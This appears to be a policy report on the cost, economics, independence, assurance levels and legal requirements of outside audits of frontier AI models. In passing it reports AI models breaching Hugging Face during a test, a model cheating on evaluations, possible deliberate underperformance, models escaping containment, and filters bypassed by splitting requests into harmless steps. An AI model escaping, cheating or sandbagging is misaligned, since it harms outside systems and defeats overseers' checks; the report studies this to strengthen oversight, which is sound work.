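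Researchers can often cut the computing needed for older benchmarks made up of single questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. With agents, the best reductions so far are between two- and three-and-a-half-fold. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a further method, which predicts early how an agent's attempt will end and then stops it. These methods help evaluators compare models but are much less useful for ruling out a rare failure. One project shrank a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, but after 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with about 0.02% after 14,000.

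Even $320,000 is a small bill for a developer, given that Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. But $9,500 for one run of one agent can be prohibitive for a university group. The cost of computing therefore limits testing by outsiders far more than testing by developers.

People usually cost more than computers. One pass through METR's benchmark of research engineering tasks takes $140 to $840 of computing. To measure human performance, METR had experts make 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which could come to about $85,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Some materials are expensive too. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios in July 2026 that unpublished software flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, though that is one evaluator's figure for one kind of test. A responsible tester would report the flaws to the software's makers, who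 would repair them, so the tester would eventually have to buy new ones.

Waiting would make many tests cheaper but also less useful. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough testing of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. An expensive test today shows what almost anyone will be able to do cheaply in a year or two. Most of the benefit of that warning goes to people other than the developer, such as a hospital that gains time to secure its network.

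### An attempt to calculate the right amount

Nobody has measured the benefit of the next evaluation, but one economist has estimated it for a wider category. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers all spending that could make it less likely that AI causes human extinction. In his model, a person divides income between consumption and safety. There is one risk of extinction, δ, at the end of a period of about ten years, and it falls as safety spending x rises. The person should keep spending until

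u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction that the last dollar would have brought if the person had consumed it. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, and βV is the present value of the life at stake. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition can be rearranged as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right side comes to 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

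That is Jones's cautious estimate. With his standard assumptions, the full model gives 15.8% of GDP, and the average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, converts the lower bound of 1% into more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". But Gilson also reports that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the 10 million simulations.

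Those zeros matter for the argument about evaluation because they occur when the risk is negligible or when spending does little to reduce it. Jones assumes that half of the risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Nobody has measured either number. With his other standard values unchanged, his formula gives zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. A reader who doubts that spending would reduce the risk much can therefore accept Jones's figures for the risk and the value of life and still reject his conclusion.

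His estimate also covers research on making models safer, defences against engineered viruses and anything else that might reduce the risk. It supports spending far more on AI risk as a whole if that spending is moderately effective, but it doesn't show how much should go to tests.

### Why nobody pays for a test that everyone can use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A published test result meets both conditions. In the dialysis example, each of the 400 hospitals would gain $5,000 from a test that costs $300,000. No hospital will pay for the test alone, and each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

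The hospitals could get around this by splitting the bill through an association, at $750 each. Sometimes a company gives the result away because it benefits in another way. Brookings cites a report in which Enkrypt AI, a security firm, found the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. The report warned companies that were considering the model, and presumably brought Enkrypt publicity. But a firm that sells protection benefits more from alarming results than from reassuring ones.

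Testers can also keep their results private, but then others have to repeat the work. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run much the same benchmark on much the same models. Most of them publish a single score and withhold the detailed records, so the next group cannot build on their work. Together, they can therefore spend too much on the same benchmark while nobody pays for the dialysis test.

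Test questions lose their value once models have trained on them, so they are not a public good in the same sense as results. An evaluator has good reason to keep the questions secret and can charge for their use, which makes a private business possible. The public-good argument is most convincing for the methods behind the tests. If someone finds a way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, every evaluator can use the discovery, including those who paid nothing for it. ARI makes this case for what it calls assurance science, though that term also covers research beyond testing, on how models work inside and how to make them resist attack.

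### Buyers who cannot see what they are getting

A vendor could pay for the dialysis test and recover the cost in its price if customers would pay more for a tested system. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains why they might not. In his main example, used cars, the owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. That is too little for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. In the extreme case, no cars are sold, even though buyers would have paid a fair price for a car they knew was good.

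The same can happen to testing. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $1 million for a system that its vendor has thoroughly tested and corrected, and up to $600,000 for an untested one. The tested system costs $750,000 to supply, and the untested one $500,000. If the hospital could tell them apart, the vendor of the tested system could make a profit of up to $250,000, and the vendor of the untested one up to $100,000.

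If the hospital cannot tell tested systems from untested ones and half the vendors are careful, it will pay at most the average, which is $800,000. A careful vendor then earns $50,000 and a careless one $300,000, so careful vendors begin to drop their tests. When only a quarter of the vendors are still careful, the hospital will pay at most $700,000, and those who still test lose money on every sale. Eventually no vendor tests, and systems sell for $600,000 or less, although the hospital and the vendors could both have been better off with tested ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI is prone to this problem, because less cautious developers can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

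The used-car argument is weaker for AI because a vendor that has not tested its system, unlike a car owner, does not know how often its product fails. The vendor needs some testing for its own purposes, if only to avoid expensive failures.

The argument also holds only if a careful vendor cannot prove its care. In the example, the vendor can earn $150,000 more with a visibly tested system than by giving up testing, so it would gain from paying up to that amount for convincing proof. Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies. In consumer electronics, companies pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products. The lemons problem should therefore create demand for certificates rather than eliminate testing.

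AI vendors can offer only weak proof that they have been careful. A careful vendor can show a hospital a high benchmark score, but a less careful rival may have a similar score because its model was trained on the test questions. Until a test can distinguish the two vendors, the careful one cannot charge more for being careful. Better tests would also increase private spending on evaluation, because vendors would have something worth buying.

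### Testers who depend on the company they test

A hospital will trust a certificate only if the tester would have refused it to a bad system. When the company under test chooses and pays the tester, the tester can lose its next contract by being strict. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are few frontier developers, so an AI evaluator could easily end up in the same position.

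Brundage and colleagues discuss several other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, customers in high-stakes industries and a levy on the whole AI industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on such arrangements, with few exceptions such as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any one of them.

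Changing who pays would not make AI evaluators independent, because they also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on [developers'] good side". Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, so even with more money they could not run a large test in the days available.

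It is uncertain how much this dependence changes results. METR relies on OpenAI for access but still published its unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Companies routinely pay for conventional security audits, a practice Brundage and colleagues regard as mature and widely adopted. This arrangement can work where standards are clear enough for others to notice a lenient auditor, but frontier AI does not have such standards yet. Extra private spending on audits may therefore buy less assurance than the same sum would in conventional security.

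The risk of being sued also deters evaluators. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer, and a customer who relied on the audit or a developer whose shares fell because of it could sue the auditor for far more than its fee. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to turn down the riskiest systems for this reason, even though those systems need outside testing most.

### Harm to people who are not customers

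If the hospital's system writes a wrong dose, the hospital can complain, claim compensation or change vendors. But if a criminal uses the underlying model to break into a water utility, the utility may never have bought anything from the developer. Economists call the utility's loss an externality. A company comparing its own costs and benefits will leave such losses out unless the law or public anger forces it to count them.

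The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a real example, since Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack. Canal's account of his search for software flaws shows how a developer can be tempted to shift costs onto outsiders. When he explained what it would cost to buy unpublished flaws, one frontier developer told him that its model could simply look for new ones on the open internet. That would have saved the purchase price and put the risk on the owners of the systems the model probed.

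Liability can partly correct this. A developer that expects to pay for the damage will test more, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost society $10 trillion and the developer is worth $1 trillion, the developer would pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Courts also need to know who caused the harm. Williams and Scurrell argue that harms to users' development, such as emotional dependence on an AI companion, appear slowly and are hard to trace to a product, so developers postpone testing for them the longest. They infer this from developers' incentives and do not measure what developers test.

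Developers also have too little incentive to protect their industry's reputation. Brundage and colleagues cite China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, each of which damaged trust in a whole industry. A developer that causes an accident would lose some of its own customers, but its rivals would lose some too, and it has no reason to spend money on preventing their losses. Careful rivals cannot fully protect themselves by testing their own models.

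Remedies for hidden quality do little to address harms to people other than the buyer. Even a buyer who could see exactly how safe a model was would pay mainly to protect their own interests. A hospital, for example, has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that is useless to bioweapon makers.

### Racing to release

Competition can shorten testing even when every developer would prefer more of it. Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million from their next models if both tested for eight weeks. If both tested for only one week, each would earn $60 million, because accidents would put customers off. If only one tested for eight weeks, it would earn $40 million and the faster one would earn $130 million. Each developer earns more with the short test whatever the other does, so both test for one week and earn $60 million instead of $100 million.

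Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Jones used the same idea in his interview with Gilson. In his version, a developer reasons that the others will carry on even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should stay in the race. Besides the commercial motive, ARI cites personal rivalry between executives and pressure from international competition.

The evidence for a race comes mostly from testers. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. But testing time could also be short because a developer sees little value in outside tests, or because it has finished most of its own before the evaluators start.

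The dilemma is also less strict than the example suggests. Developers face the same choice with every new model, and there are few enough of them to watch one another. They can also decide against an early release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unpublished software flaws, and it withheld the model from the public. One such decision doesn't disprove the pressure to release early, but it shows that a developer can resist it when the danger is obvious. The pressure probably does the most harm to tests for dangers that nobody has noticed yet, because delaying a launch for them is hardest to justify.

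### Where customers pay for safety and where nobody does

One argument against the claim of market failure is that a developer selling to banks and hospitals has strong reasons to test, because these customers negotiate contracts, employ security staff and can sue. Brookings similarly argued that untested models scare away people and institutions looking for reliable products. Brookings wanted to keep the government's testing institute, but if it is right about customers, developers already lose money when they test too little. Some developers do put effort into testing, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks show.

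The same critic can doubt that more money would buy anything useful. Hugging Face cites a test of airline customer service in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks. Another study found that 12 of 17 agent benchmarks lacked suitable held-out tasks to check whether agents had merely been tuned to the published ones. Spending more on individual runs also does not reliably produce higher scores. One agent cost $1,577 to run on a web-browsing benchmark and scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171.

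A weak test can be worse than no test if a hospital trusts the result. This is a serious objection to paying for more runs of existing benchmarks. It is a weaker objection to paying to repair those benchmarks or build better ones, because the same evidence suggests that a lot of useful work is left there.

The claim about customers holds better for some kinds of customer than for others. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes four ways for AI companies to make money: selling to businesses, selling to governments, selling to consumers, and using AI internally. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they should demand more safety. Consumers often cannot judge what they are buying, and some of the harm falls on other people. When a company uses its own models internally, outsiders may not know what the models can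 do. CNAS bases this on existing research and dozens of confidential interviews. It does not measure demand or claim that one kind of market causes better outcomes.

A large bank can demand evidence about reliability and data protection, and its vendor has good reason to provide it, so the case for a general market failure is weak for this kind of testing. A small hospital that buys the same product may benefit from that evidence if the vendor shares it and it applies to hospitals. But nobody will have paid for the dialysis cases unless hospitals find a way to pay for them together. The public-good and lemons arguments still hold for these missing tests, which many small operators need but no large customer asks for.

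Consumers are in a weaker position than the small hospital, because they have no head of IT and are unlikely to read a technical report. Brundage and colleagues also note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on business customers or on releasing products. Customers have even less influence over what a developer does with a model before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a sufficiently capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

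Harm to outsiders is therefore the most robust explanation for the shortage, since no group of customers pays to prevent it. This explanation applies most clearly to tests of whether a model can help with weapons, hack or escape control. Racing between developers makes the shortage worse, but its effect is harder to demonstrate, and evaluators' dependence on developers reduces what each private dollar buys. The size of the shortage cannot be calculated while developers do not disclose their spending and nobody knows how much harm another million dollars of testing would prevent.

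## How mature the evaluation of AI models is

A vendor that wants to show a hospital it protects patient data can hire a firm to try to break into its network. It can also get an ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that it manages information security according to an international standard. The hospital's head of IT has seen such certificates and knows roughly how far to trust them. The vendor has no equally familiar evidence to offer about the frontier model inside its product.

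Six signs of a mature testing field are missing or only partly in place for frontier AI models: agreed methods, enough qualified evaluators, access to what evaluators need to see, independence from the companies they test, a standard form for reporting results, and consequences when a product fails. More money would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

### Evaluators do not yet agree on methods

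Suppose two evaluators test whether the same model can help a criminal break into a hospital's network. One gives the model a single attempt at each task and counts only a working attack as success. The other gives it ten attempts and also counts a useful hint. Both can call their work a cybersecurity evaluation, yet they may reach opposite conclusions.

Differences like these are normal, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators make different assumptions about who might attack and how, score answers differently, and set different thresholds for calling a capability dangerous. Often nobody has written down what would count as a pass. Evaluations are also hard for others to repeat, because evaluators often keep their prompts private and leave technical details out of their reports. A small difference in the model version, or even in the timing of the requests, can change the result.

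Some evaluators have begun to work on common standards. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators should disclose who they are, what they were allowed to examine and publish, and any conflicts of interest, and their pay must not depend on the result. AEF-1 leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. That is sensible while methods are changing so quickly, but two evaluations could meet the standard and still contradict each other.

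In Fathom's essay *The Missing Layer*, Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, says that traditional assurance works for products that give the same output for the same input "100 times out of 100", but doesn't really work for models whose answers vary. Mount Sinai checks its AI tools with measured error rates, a second model that grades the output, and human sign-off. Fathom, which advocates independent verification of AI, found that even the most careful organisations were building such procedures largely from scratch.

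### A few hundred people, mostly in two countries

The few hundred people who evaluate the safety of frontier models full time work mainly for a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum represent the non-government groups well. They are METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI (where Miles Brundage works), Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, the research institute RAND, and the Princeton group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

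Most evaluators specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks, Transluce studies models' internal workings, and Apollo Research tests for deception. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to get past models' safeguards. An audit of a whole company would need several of these skills, plus a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result. Some of the skills it would need may not exist yet. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, meaning how seriously its staff take safety in their daily work.

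They also knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Chinese data law can prevent foreign evaluators from working on a system remotely, and American export and investment controls create similar obstacles in the other direction. At least one Chinese laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, mentions third-party audits in its risk framework, so the absence of outside tests may be due more to a shortage of evaluators than to lack of interest.

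The field could not currently supply the most thorough kind of audit to every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues think it could probably provide simpler audits for most developers if it recruited from universities, accounting firms and companies that test computer security. Money would help pay for training and for salaries that compete with those of the developers.

A larger field would also need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that companies have no standard way to vet an evaluator. Dave Garland, who invests in technology for the property industry, complained that vendors buy badges from small compliance firms after a limited demonstration. He also said that vendors cite the underlying model's reputation as proof that their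 own product works, which he compared to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable. A few interviews are not enough to establish how common these practices are, but a hospital would have trouble spotting them.

### Developers decide what evaluators see

Black-box access, which any customer has, is the most limited kind. Gray-box access adds some information about how the model arrives at an answer, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to words. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity as it runs. An evaluator may also need training data, the developer's internal documents and versions of the model with the safeguards removed.

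By the end of 2025, METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes had gone beyond black-box access in a few trials. According to Brundage and colleagues, even in these trials the evaluators received only some written reasoning, models that do not refuse requests, a limited set of internal documents, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

Even black-box testing often goes wrong for mundane reasons. When its servers are busy, a developer may switch to a weaker version of the model without telling the evaluator. It may also update the model halfway through a test, which makes the earlier results useless. Some connection faults appear only after hours of running. Developers also often decline to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions, so the same test may be worthless for the next model.

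Some of the testers who told Axios in July 2026 about short deadlines and shared connections said they were getting less time than before. The size of the change is unclear, because Axios does not say how many testers it spoke to and evaluators had already complained of very short testing windows the year before. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks short deadlines, poor connections and expensive benchmarks all have the same cause: developers give access voluntarily.

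If he is right, a larger budget for evaluators would change little. Developers could offer more time and a better connection at modest cost, but they are justified in being careful about deeper access, because anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders safely. Before a merger, for instance, companies let a separate team read confidential files in a closed environment and keep that team out of business decisions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried something similar for AI, using software from OpenMined and protected chips to keep each side's confidential material from the other. So far they have done this only with small systems that no customer uses.

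### Independence is difficult when access is voluntary

Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Developers negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential, so outsiders rarely know whether the developer had a say in what the evaluator tested or published.

Established professions have rules for such conflicts. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI evaluator would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that evaluators should also take on other work. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues would let them help with an audit if they disclose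 their holdings, but not lead one.

A developer can also choose not to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with them. Google DeepMind also uses them but does not name them, and at the start of 2026 Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible right now".

### Keeping a model inside its test

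The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI evaluators now have to keep the models they test from escaping, just as a laboratory has to contain the dangerous viruses it studies.

When Brundage and colleagues described secure test environments in January 2026, they mostly wanted to stop evaluators from leaking a developer's secrets and developers from watching the tests. After the July breach, a test environment also has to keep a very capable model from escaping.

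This makes the demand for better access harder to meet. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators need versions without safeguards, which would do the most damage if they escaped. Evaluators also want tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. The easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to real systems, which gives the model a way to escape. A small non-profit may be excellent at designing test questions but unable to contain the model it is testing.

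Chan told Axios that tighter isolation, closer monitoring and earlier testing all help, but that none of them solves the problem when the model is much smarter than the people trying to contain it. Some evaluators want to test models during training, which would also give them more time but would require far more access than most developers have allowed.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends three years inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell these reports apart. An evaluator might, for example, be checking a developer's claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own and that it never releases a model until its safety team has signed off.

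At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor examines one system, usually for a few weeks. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning, switch off some of the filters, and see a few internal documents. It accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It can report that it found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would notice a danger that shows up in standard tests, but could easily miss one that takes skill to elicit. It cannot verify that the safety team signs off on every release.

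In an **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit, the auditor spends months at the company with gray-box access, reads records of past decisions and incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. It repeats some of the developer's own tests, looks for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and checks that the model it examined is the one the company sells. It can then say that the safety team approved this release and that the developer did not pick only its best results. It has to assume that the parts it did not examine resemble the parts it did, and that nobody is actively deceiving it. The company could still hide another model that it had trained secretly.

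At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several auditors work with the company for years and may examine any system, document or decision. They have white-box access and track the company's computing use, because a large secret training run would use a lot of computing power. They can state that the company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size. That conclusion still depends on their monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone other than the developer has to pay the auditors.

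At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the developer will try to cheat. Separate teams check one another's work, inspect buildings without notice, test chips for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. They can tell whether the developer is keeping to an agreement even if it is determined to break it. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of and a flaw in well-studied encryption. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

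| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When it might be possible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with some investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments |
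| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They put the best practice when they wrote at AAL-1, and recommend that level for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. By their estimates, AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost about $10 million, which equals the US government's annual allocation to its testing centre. Companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford that, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why a developer stops at AAL-1. Much of the technology for AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needs to be developed, and research funding could make a real difference there.

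The higher audit levels cover the whole company because accurate findings about one model can still mislead. Developers run many versions of their models at once, some adapted for particular customers. An auditor might correctly find the main version well protected while a hospital's vendor uses one with looser filters. The developer might also change a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a vendor's software splits the request into harmless-looking steps.

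The scale describes how thoroughly an auditor looks for problems, but not what share of them the auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues call it a preliminary sketch and give no measured detection rate for any level. They also note that financial audits, which are much older, have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. A hospital should therefore treat AAL-2 as better evidence than AAL-1, but not assume it is strong evidence.

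### What outsiders get to read

The hospital will see only what the developer or the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined. Evaluators sometimes publish more than the developer does, but their contracts may limit what they can say.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full report on a model's weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows one way to handle this. METR read the unredacted document and could then say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which gave readers an outside judgment on redactions they could not check themselves.

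A standard report would state what the auditor examined, what it was refused, how much assurance the audit offers, and the reasons for its conclusions. It should also say when the audit expires. In aviation, an organisation must seek a new approval if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to lapse similarly when a model or its safeguards change significantly, though there is no agreement on how large a change would count.

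### What the law will require

Several governments have started to write outside checks into law or official codes.

| Instrument | What it does | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators | Many developers had signed by January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must pass through an independent compliance audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
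| California SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law | 1 January 2029 |

The European code is voluntary, but developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator could matter a great deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

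Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require audits. The Illinois requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

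The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) improves on current practice in several ways. Auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature.

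The audit covers less than a hospital might expect. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer has published it, covered the required topics and followed it. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. A system that gets doses wrong in discharge letters would not qualify, even if many hospitals used it. An auditor who finds that the developer broke its own rules must describe the deviation and can recommend improvements, but the audit provisions give the auditor no power to stop a release.

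Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Brundage and colleagues found that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to adapt rules from other fields or help to write new ones before 2028. The law also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, which may help to uncover problems that auditors miss. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must update these employees every month on the concerns they raised.

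California has started by organising the market for audits. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), auditors can apply for official recognition if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies they assess. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that no developer or operator has to hire a recognised auditor. The main incentive to hire one is that a company sued over harm from its AI can cite the audit as relevant evidence, though the audit does not settle the case.

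AB 1405 deals with who may call themselves an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from its registry and refer the case for enforcement. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit.

A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature while it was still a bill. According to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public hearings, she argued that a registry without objective standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The concern is fair, since a hospital might take a registration number for proof of competence. But standards could take years, and without a registry nobody would have a simple way to exclude a dishonest auditor in the meantime. The timing is awkward in any case, because Illinois will require audits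 from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to be open.

### Whether audits turn into box-ticking

Many people who have been through an audit will suspect that auditing AI models produces paperwork rather than safety, and Brundage and colleagues take this objection seriously. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target start to work towards it and neglect its purpose. They add that official standards usually take years to change, while AI models change within months. In aviation, regulators relied too much on Boeing to certify its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

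Under the Illinois law, an AI developer that wants a clean audit report has a reason to promise as little as possible in its framework. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for cyber risks for eight weeks but takes only six. Another promises only to "assess cyber risks appropriately" and runs a benchmark for an afternoon. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first developer but might find nothing wrong at the second. Publishing the framework limits this problem somewhat, because customers and journalists can see how vague it is.

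Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems by any method that works, and a tester who only followed a checklist would do the job badly. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to include the same kind of improvised attack. They would fix an audit's aims and leave the methods to the auditor, who would keep the test questions secret and could widen the investigation when something looked wrong. An audit is most likely to become a formality when the auditor only compares one document with another, and the Illinois law requires little more than that. Even such an audit can reveal that a safety team never signed off on a release.

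AI auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of financial auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions, which would show directly whether the first audit was more than a formality. Financial auditing still has conflicts of interest despite the PCAOB, so a similar body for AI would reduce the problem without removing it. California's power to investigate auditors and remove them from its registry is a small step in the same direction, but the state has until 2029 to open the registry.

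## How an operator decides whether to deploy with uncertain evidence

A hospital considering an AI system for its discharge letters has to decide without knowing how often the system will fail. Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback, because doctors go on writing the letters by hand.

Trust is the hospital's willingness to rely on the system. Trustworthiness is whether the system works as well and as safely as the hospital needs. A vendor can raise trust with a good sales presentation without changing the system, and it can fix a dangerous fault without any customer noticing. The trust gap can therefore mean that a hospital trusts the system too much or too little.

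Some operators trust AI systems too much, and others may trust them too little. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that Air Canada's chatbot confidently produced false information, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Dave Garland, the property technology investor, told Fathom that companies in older industries are "completely paralyzed by the level of uncertainty" around AI agents. He is one investor, and nobody knows how many of the systems these companies turned down would have worked. Counts of AI incidents show only the cases of too much trust, because unsound systems in use eventually lead to complaints and lawsuits, while sound systems that nobody uses leave no record.

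Good evidence should raise confidence in sound systems and lower it in unsound ones. If adoption were the only measure of a testing programme's success, every system it rightly stopped would count as a failure.

### What a test is worth to one operator

In this invented example, an AI system would bring a hospital £2 million a year after running costs. A serious failure, such as a leak of the whole patient database, would cost £50 million. The hospital believes the yearly chance of such a failure is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely.

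The two average 5.5%, so the expected loss is 5.5% of £50 million, or £2.75 million a year. This is more than the £2 million benefit, so the hospital declines to deploy. It would deploy only if it thought the chance of failure was below 4%, where the expected loss equals the benefit.

With a perfect test, the hospital would know which system it has. If the chance of failure is 1%, the expected loss is £0.5 million and the hospital gains £1.5 million a year by deploying. If the chance is 10%, it doesn't deploy and gains nothing. The two results are equally likely, so the hospital gains an average of £0.75 million a year with the test and nothing without it. This difference, which economists call the value of information, is the most the hospital should pay for the test.

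Real tests are sometimes wrong, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever system the hospital has. After a pass, the hospital can be 80% sure that it has the safer system. The chance of failure is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, the expected loss is £1.4 million, and deploying brings an expected net gain of £0.6 million. The system will pass half the time, so the test is worth £0.3 million a year.

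A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this hospital. A pass would lower the chance of failure to 4.6%, which is still above 4%, so the hospital would decline to deploy whatever the result.

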